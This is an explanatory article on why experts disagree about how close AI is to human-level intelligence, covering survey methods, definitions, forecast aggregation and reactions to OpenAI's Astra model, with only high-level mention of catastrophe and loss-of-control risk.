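# How far AI is from human-level intelligence: what experts disagree about, and what it says about long-term risk

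## What are experts disagreeing about?

Human-level AI means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In public, it is most often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no agreed definition or test. Researchers' estimates of when it will exist differ by decades, and some researchers think it could lead to human extinction. The dispute has become public through announcements by frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or soon would.

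### AI in December 2026

Most published expert opinion predates the systems people now use. The best current models can do some work that no person had managed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in a language that a computer can check, and that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checking programs.

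Models also finish long software jobs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, had about even odds of completing tasks that take a human engineer twelve hours, though the statistical range for that estimate ran from five to 66 hours. Models are weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities and employs Cotra, had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

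Older opinions should be read with this in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, when they had seen no models later than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Their combined forecast was that AI would not have an even chance of solving a mathematical problem of this rank for another 27 years.

### Four separate claims

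Someone who says human-level AI is "close" or "far off" may be making a claim about what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, when human-level AI will arrive, or how likely a catastrophe is. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

Current ability is the easiest to test, since researchers can give a model tasks and count its successes, but they still disagree about which tasks matter.

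The speed of progress is harder to measure, because the yardstick has to stay fixed while the systems change. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Its researchers estimate that time for each task, then fit a curve that uses it to predict a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

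Experts disagree about whether that pace holds outside the benchmark. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities were getting harder to measure. A day later, Naam objected in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had recorded on its own internal work. Naam grants that today's models are impressive but disputes how fast real work is changing.

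Forecasting when AI will reach human level requires estimating both how fast it is improving and how much is still missing. A researcher who thinks current methods lack something essential can accept all the data on METR's chart and still expect a long wait.

The chance of catastrophe depends on technical progress, but also on how advanced systems behave, who controls them, and whether safety research and governments keep up. A catastrophe could also happen before AI reaches human level. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems short of AGI could be dangerous in cyberattacks or biology.

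Two invented researchers, Anna and David, use the same model every day and agree completely about what it can do. It writes good code and proves theorems that neither of them could, but its ideas for new experiments are poor. Anna thinks models are improving quickly at everything that matters, and she gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2032. David thinks most of the improvement is in work that a computer can check, and he gives a 50% chance by 2065. Yet David puts the chance of catastrophe this century higher, at 15%, because he doubts that anyone will learn to control a machine more capable than its makers, however long they have to prepare. Anna puts it at 2%, because she expects companies to find and fix dangerous behaviour in weaker models first.

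Survey respondents also combine these views in different ways. In the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields gave both a date for AGI and a probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that differences in AGI dates statistically account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The link may be stronger among researchers at large, because half of the group's AGI dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and such a narrow spread tends to shrink a correlation.

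### What the terms mean

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, so it is only as clear as the definition of that level. Grace and colleagues, who run the AI Impacts surveys, define two levels. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour is reached when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. Sarma and colleagues say full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's wording. This is an easy mistake, and respondents may have made it too, since the dates by which they gave each level a 50% chance are almost seventy years apart, even though the definitions are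 nearly identical.

Other surveys define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel whose definition leaves out physical work. The February 2026 survey of safety leaders included physical work, and several respondents said that robotics would make their forecast dates later.

| Term | What the machines must be able to do | Physical work | Cost |
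|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better than human workers | Not excluded | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Not excluded | Cheaper than people |
| HLMI (an older survey by Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Not excluded | No condition |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | At most five times human labour |
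| AGI (survey of safety leaders) | More than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better than people | Included | Cheaper than people |

Even forecasters who share a definition may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and work, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

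Experts also define disaster differently. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. People in the field often call their estimate of its probability "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Several of the safety leaders said they would not count a future run by AIs as disempowerment if human values still shaped it.

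Some surveys cover harms far smaller than human extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* sets the threshold for catastrophe at ten million deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecast in May and June 2026 was a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. That forecast does not measure whether experts expect humanity to survive.

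Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds human-level AI. It is higher than the overall risk from human-level AI if there is a chance that nobody builds it. Grace and colleagues asked for both estimates. In one question they told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and in others they asked about "future AI advances" without that assumption.

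### How to read a probability forecast

The best-known result from the October 2023 survey is a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That leaves a 50% chance that HLMI arrives after 2047 or never, and a 90% chance that it has not arrived by 2027, so its absence in 2028 would not refute the forecast. Both estimates are conditional on science continuing "without major negative disruption", an assumption stated in the question.

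Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The 2047 date comes from averaging researchers' forecasts, so it is not the typical researcher's date, although writers often report it as the median estimate. Suppose one person is certain that HLMI will arrive before 2030 and another is certain it will arrive after 2100. Averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance that HLMI will have arrived by any given year between 2030 and 2100, which neither of them believes. An early figure like "10% by 2027" can likewise come from a minority who think HLMI is very near, while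 most respondents put the chance close to zero.

Some timelines carry a condition that is easy to drop. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Supposing that it happens, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the plain probability for each year, multiply by 0.8:

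- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

Without the condition, the date by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving therefore falls somewhere in the late 2050s, so the headline year of 2050 is too early by most of a decade. This estimate is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions, which may come from different people.

Estimates of risk can look very different depending on whether an author quotes the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. The mean is their sum divided by their number, so a few very high answers can pull it well above the median. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 15.6%, mostly because of one person. The gap was similar in the 2023 survey, where 1,321 researchers answering one extinction question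 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

### Who counts as an expert

Conference authors are the largest group anyone has surveyed. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those the invitation reached. These researchers are worth asking because they know the methods at first hand and have watched progress come and stall. But Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, with no special skill at forecasting or at judging the politics and economics that will also shape the outcome.

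Staff at frontier companies work with unreleased models and know what their employers plan to build, but they also have money and reputation at stake. In their review, Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most heavily often make the boldest claims about timelines, so the spending and the forecasts are not independent evidence. They also note that even colleagues who share a background, an employer and a body of evidence can disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it would be.

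AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might fail or escape control, and few others have thought as much about catastrophe. This makes their arguments valuable, but the researchers are not a representative sample of experts, because people who think AGI is remote or the danger slight have less reason to enter the field. The 59 safety leaders gave a median risk of 25%, five times the conference authors' figure. Self-selection can raise estimates even further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on a nearly identical extinction question, more than two years after the 2023 survey.

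Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years. They are practised at expressing uncertainty as probabilities, and most have careers that don't depend on AI. Nobody knows whether their skill extends to unprecedented events decades away, because no one has a record of forecasting those.

The word "expert" in a headline may refer to any of these people, or a mixture. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy researchers, plus 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013, only 29 were among the hundred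 most-cited authors in AI, while 72 came from a conference devoted to AGI.

### A puzzle about practitioners

Many people who build, study or apply AI for a living call today's systems limited but still see a real chance of disaster. Ben Goertzel, who helped to found AGI research, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. Yet he has long expected machines to surpass people. The conference authors surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a good machine-learning paper within 19 years. In the same survey, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run result of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. These views are consistent because the risk estimates concern machines that do not yet exist. It is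 less clear how much a low opinion of current systems should reduce those estimates.

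## When do AI researchers expect human-level AI?

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. He offered five answers, from five years to more than 50, and "more than 50" was the most popular. In the summer of 2022, 50 years later, researchers answering a much larger survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within another 38 years.

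### Early polls

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies, from about 31% of the people they invited. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was less demanding than those in later surveys. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that HLMI would exist by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance that it would exist by 2075.

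AI Impacts, a research group, ran its first survey with academic collaborators in 2016. They wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all of the questions, so the 2016 survey is now most useful as a baseline. Another team surveyed researchers in 2019 but reworded the definition of HLMI, so its dates aren't directly comparable.

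### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

The three AI Impacts surveys gave these dates for a 50% chance of each level:

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June 12 to August 3, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 5 to 24, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey was much larger because the team wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team had working email addresses for 18,459 authors. In a pilot, it first offered payment to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50.

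Even so, 85% of the researchers invited did not answer. If people who expect rapid progress are more likely to respond, the forecast dates will be too early. Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates, but senior researchers, those with more than 1,000 citations, were only 69% as likely to take part as the average author. These checks compare people by career and background, so they can't show whether researchers with similar careers were more likely to reply if they were excited about AI.

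To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of questions. The HLMI forecast comes from 1,714 people and the full-automation forecast from 774.

The combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved less, from 2029 to 2027. The four added venues do not explain the shift, since researchers who published there gave similar answers to those who published at NeurIPS and ICML. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since Grace and colleagues found that it would very rarely produce a difference this large among respondents who named a year for a given probability. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and many researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. The survey can't separate the effect of better systems from that of a changed public mood.

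In all three surveys, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

AI Impacts has not published any newer results than these. The 2023 survey came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025, so a "2025" figure from it describes opinion from two years earlier. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the project, said that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. As of January 2026, the only later post about the survey on the AI Impacts blog answered questions about its methodology.

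### Two ways of asking for a date

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for timelines in one of two ways. With the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. With the fixed-years wording, they estimated the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The respondents' forecasts differed depending on how the question was worded. Those asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years put it 34 years away. Someone with settled beliefs should give the same forecast either way. If you think there is a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years, you can answer "20 years" to the first question or "50%" to the second. The second wording had also produced later dates in 2016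 and 2022.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the individual answers to the 2023 survey. The median answers to each question were as follows.

| What the respondent had to estimate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
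| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

One possible reason for the difference is that asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely implies that such a year exists. A sceptic who sees the fixed-years wording can answer 0% for all three years. The difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it doesn't explain that shift, because both surveys used both wordings. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

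### Why does full automation come so much later?

The survey's largest puzzle is the difference between the two columns of that table. The combined forecasts put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, but it should come no later than HLMI, or at least very soon after it. Once HLMI arrives, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation such as surgery or truck driving is either a complex task or a bundle of simpler ones, so machines can do every occupation too.

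Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. Sarma and colleagues make it look less strange than it is by describing HLMI in this comparison as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which would naturally come sooner. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, and the respondents in 2023 never saw it.

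Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who feared a war or a ban on AI research could therefore have given later dates for full automation, but this can't be the main explanation. The typical respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and full automation a 2% chance, so disruption alone could explain the gap only if people thought it more than 90% likely.

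The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. So they had already thought about a job they expected to be exceptionally hard to automate. People answering the HLMI question got no such prompt and may have thought of the tasks they knew best, many of which are done on a computer. Everyone asked about full automation got these questions first, so we can't tell from the data how much they affected the answers.

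Respondents may also have thought about adoption, although both questions included an instruction to ignore it. Unlike "task", the word "occupation" brings to mind licences, employers and customers who prefer a person.

The survey contains one rough check on which date fits better with researchers' other beliefs. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. An area that had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, for example, would need another 15 to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because people would still have a lot of other work to do after AI reached human level in one area,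 such as image recognition.

Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely mention the later date, the one for full automation. Of the 20 that Adamczewski checked, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

### From thousands of answers to one curve

Fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves both involve choices that can change the combined forecast.

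The choice of curve matters little. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, a family of curves with only two adjustable numbers, so each curve can pass exactly through two points but usually misses a third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but replacing them with curves that passed through all three points hardly changed the average.

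The choice of average matters much more. Averaging the years that people name doesn't work, because a few enormous answers dominate the result. The mean number of years until a 90% chance of full automation was about a million. Averaging the probabilities for each year avoids this problem, but a minority of skeptics can then limit how high the average goes. If a fifth of respondents put the chance near zero, the average can't rise much above 80%, however certain everyone else is. Many respondents did put the chance of full automation near zero even for 2100, while another large group put it near 100%. As a result, the averaged forecast does not reach 80% until 2843.

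Adamczewski instead takes the median probability for each year, not the average. He also pools the answers about HLMI and full automation, with equal weight, because he treats them as two wordings of one question. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

A headline date of 2073 would at least stop people from quoting 2047 and ignoring the other question. But 2073 is a compromise between two answers that differ, and it would change if the questions were weighted differently. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling them is an improvement, and has very little confidence that using the middle probability is better than using the average. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

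### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited a standing panel in 2025 and has questioned it about once a month since, instead of surveying a new sample every few years. The panel, known as LEAP, is meant to map the full range of views about AI among experts and the public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Questioning the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because the sample was different. But the institute chose the experts, so LEAP has no response rate comparable with those of the AI Impacts surveys.

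LEAP's most recent AGI forecasts come from its eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both thought it 80% likely that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

These are forecasts of the panel's opinion, which may lag behind the technology. If a system met the definition in 2040 but half the panellists doubted the tests for another five years, the correct answer to the question would be 2045. The institute needs some rule like this because no one could measure a system against every professional in every occupation. A footnote in its summary also defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th-percentile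 professional in the question.

LEAP and the 2023 survey are hard to reconcile. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, so its AGI should arrive before HLMI. Its panellists had also seen two and a half more years of progress. Yet their date is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, and later still without the condition that AGI is recognised this century. LEAP's mixture of economists, policy researchers and computer scientists may be more cautious than a sample of conference authors. The difference may also come from the methods. LEAP reports the median expert's date, and a similar calculation on the 2023 answers gives 2073 when it includes the full-automation question, which is later than LEAP's date. These two surveys therefore cannot show whether experts' timelines became longer or shorter between 2023 and 2026.

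Panellists think AI will probably have a large impact even before 2050. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did, including an 11% chance that its impact will be comparable to the rise of humans.

LEAP's eighth wave came before the release of OpenAI's Astra in September 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and LEAP has not published a newer AGI timeline. The forecast dates in the next one may be earlier, because AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

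### Groups that expect AGI sooner

People who choose to work on AI risk, or who forecast AI progress as a hobby, give much earlier dates. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of existing by 2030 and an even chance by 2033, even though the definition included physical work. No respondent put the even-odds date later than 2045. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk and had agreed to the publication of their answers.

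By contrast, a quarter of the conference authors gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 when Adamczewski pooled their answers on HLMI and full automation. The two years of progress between the surveys may explain part of the difference, but self-selection must explain a lot of it, especially at a summit on existential risk.

Forecasters in another survey gave even earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median date of 2030 for HLMI, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition leaves out physical work and has no cost requirement, so it is easier to meet than the AI Impacts version. The figure comes from the previous year's survey, which ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). The survey had 421 respondents, who could skip any question.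 Anyone could take part, so there is no response rate, and people who already followed AI closely were the most likely to respond.

The AI Futures Project's own staff have since moved to even earlier dates, though for a narrower milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI.

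Such a system could still fall short of HLMI, since designing better AI is only one kind of work. Lifland and colleagues expect it to help build much more capable successors quickly. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were less sure about such acceleration. When asked to assume that HLMI exists, they gave a median estimate of a 10% chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within 30.

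Staff at frontier AI companies disagree with other researchers too, so their views don't settle the question. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from those companies and from universities, held in August and September 2025. They disagreed about when AI would automate AI research and whether an explosive acceleration would follow.

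### What moved, and how far apart researchers are

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 16 months. The date for full automation moved 28 years later in the first period and 48 years earlier in the second.

A small change in probability can move a distant date by many years, so these jumps are less dramatic than they sound. In the averaged 2023 forecast, the probability of full automation rises from 20% to 50% over about 60 years, or roughly half a percentage point a year. If everyone raised their probabilities by five points, the 50% date would come about ten years sooner.

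Forecasts for specific tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so there was less room for a large shift. Of 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though the expected date for HLMI had moved earlier. Researchers apparently do not derive their HLMI forecasts from their forecasts for individual tasks.

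Disagreement within a single survey is greater than most of these changes. In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have an even chance of existing gave a median answer of 20, but the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 years (2030) to 50 years (2073). That range is three times as wide as the 14-year gap between the conference authors' combined date and the safety leaders' median. The published chart can hide this disagreement because the narrow band around its forecast shows only how precisely the team knows the average. A larger sample makes the band narrower even if respondents disagree as much as before.

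The range in LEAP's forecast, from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065, shows how unsure a typical expert is, but it shows little about how much the experts disagree. Answers to a question from 2025 show that disagreement better. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in 2026.

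## Why do experts disagree about how close the same system is?

Experts disagree about existing AI systems almost as much as they do about the future. The clearest recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Within a week, some prominent people had declared that AGI had arrived, while others said it plainly had not.

### What people said about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was less definite before the launch in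 Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "blurry" and expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The advance he stressed most was Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test his September post did not mention (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). On the day of the September post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*).

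Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called Astra itself impressive but doubted that its abilities would hold up on open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

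Neither Marcus nor Walsh rejected Astra's published scores. Brockman and Huang have an obvious commercial interest in the announcement, and Marcus has spent years arguing the other side, but their motives don't show who is right.

### Four tests, four answers

Brockman and Huang did not name a test that Astra had passed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", and the company has also described it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward. She said that "smarter" means little until someone specifies which humans, at what tasks, and with which tools. She does not believe Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it against,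 but the lack of a definition is equally a reason not to conclude that Astra falls short of AGI.

Researchers have proposed dozens of tests anyway. Four of them show how much the choice matters:

- ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit that published Astra's scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.
- The Marcus–Brundage tasks are the subject of a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher.
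- Levels of AGI is a grading scheme that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023.
- LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, uses a definition based on jobs.

| Test | What would count as AGI | Astra's position |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | No score is enough by itself | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Eight of ten tasks | Far short at launch, by Marcus's account |
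| Levels of AGI | Several grades, from "emerging" to "superhuman" | At least "emerging"; higher grades unsettled |
| LEAP's definition | 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk job, at the level of a top-tenth professional | Not met |

In ARC-AGI-3, a player faces an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. Astra's two scores came from the same model with different kinds of memory. In the standard setup, the model kept only the notes it wrote and lost the rest of its reasoning between requests. In the other, the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long sessions so that the model could reuse earlier work.

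Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the fuller memory and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best standard score at the highest effort.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that setup. The other setup is closer to how OpenAI designed Astra to run. It is arguably also closer to the human test, since the people who set the baseline had no notepad but could use their memories.

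ARC Prize believes that even a perfect score on its games would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It builds the games to find what AI still lacks. A system that fails games people can solve is missing something, but passing them doesn't rule out other gaps. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a lot of real work.

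Most people would not complete enough of the Marcus–Brundage tasks to pass. Some are ordinary, such as following a new film well enough to laugh at the right moments, or learning a new video game within hours. But three require an Oscar-calibre screenplay, Pulitzer-calibre books and a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system that did everything else would complete seven of the ten tasks, one fewer than the eight it needs.

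Forrester fairly objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by adopting them after he had helped write a less demanding definition, based on a well-educated adult. The dates don't support that charge, because he agreed on the ten tasks in 2024 and that definition came out in October 2025.

On launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. One that now looks within reach is converting mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. OpenAI used Astra to do this for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but the task covers arbitrary proofs, so one success doesn't complete it. AGI Society also points out that a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and warns against crediting Astra with the combined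 abilities of several systems.

Levels of AGI separates how broad a system's abilities are from how good it is at each. A general system is "emerging" if it matches an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "competent" if it does as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI in 2023, so Astra is AGI in that weak sense. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, similarly told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. It is harder to say whether Astra is competent, because benchmark scores rarely show how it compares with skilled adults, and AGI Society found that some proposed abilities had not been tested directly.

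LEAP's definition requires the most breadth. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that falls short in even one doesn't meet it. AI research is one of these occupations, and OpenAI's own records from the month after Astra's launch show its agents falling well short there.

### An average, a best case and a worst case

Those records appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% for tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would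 take four to eight hours.

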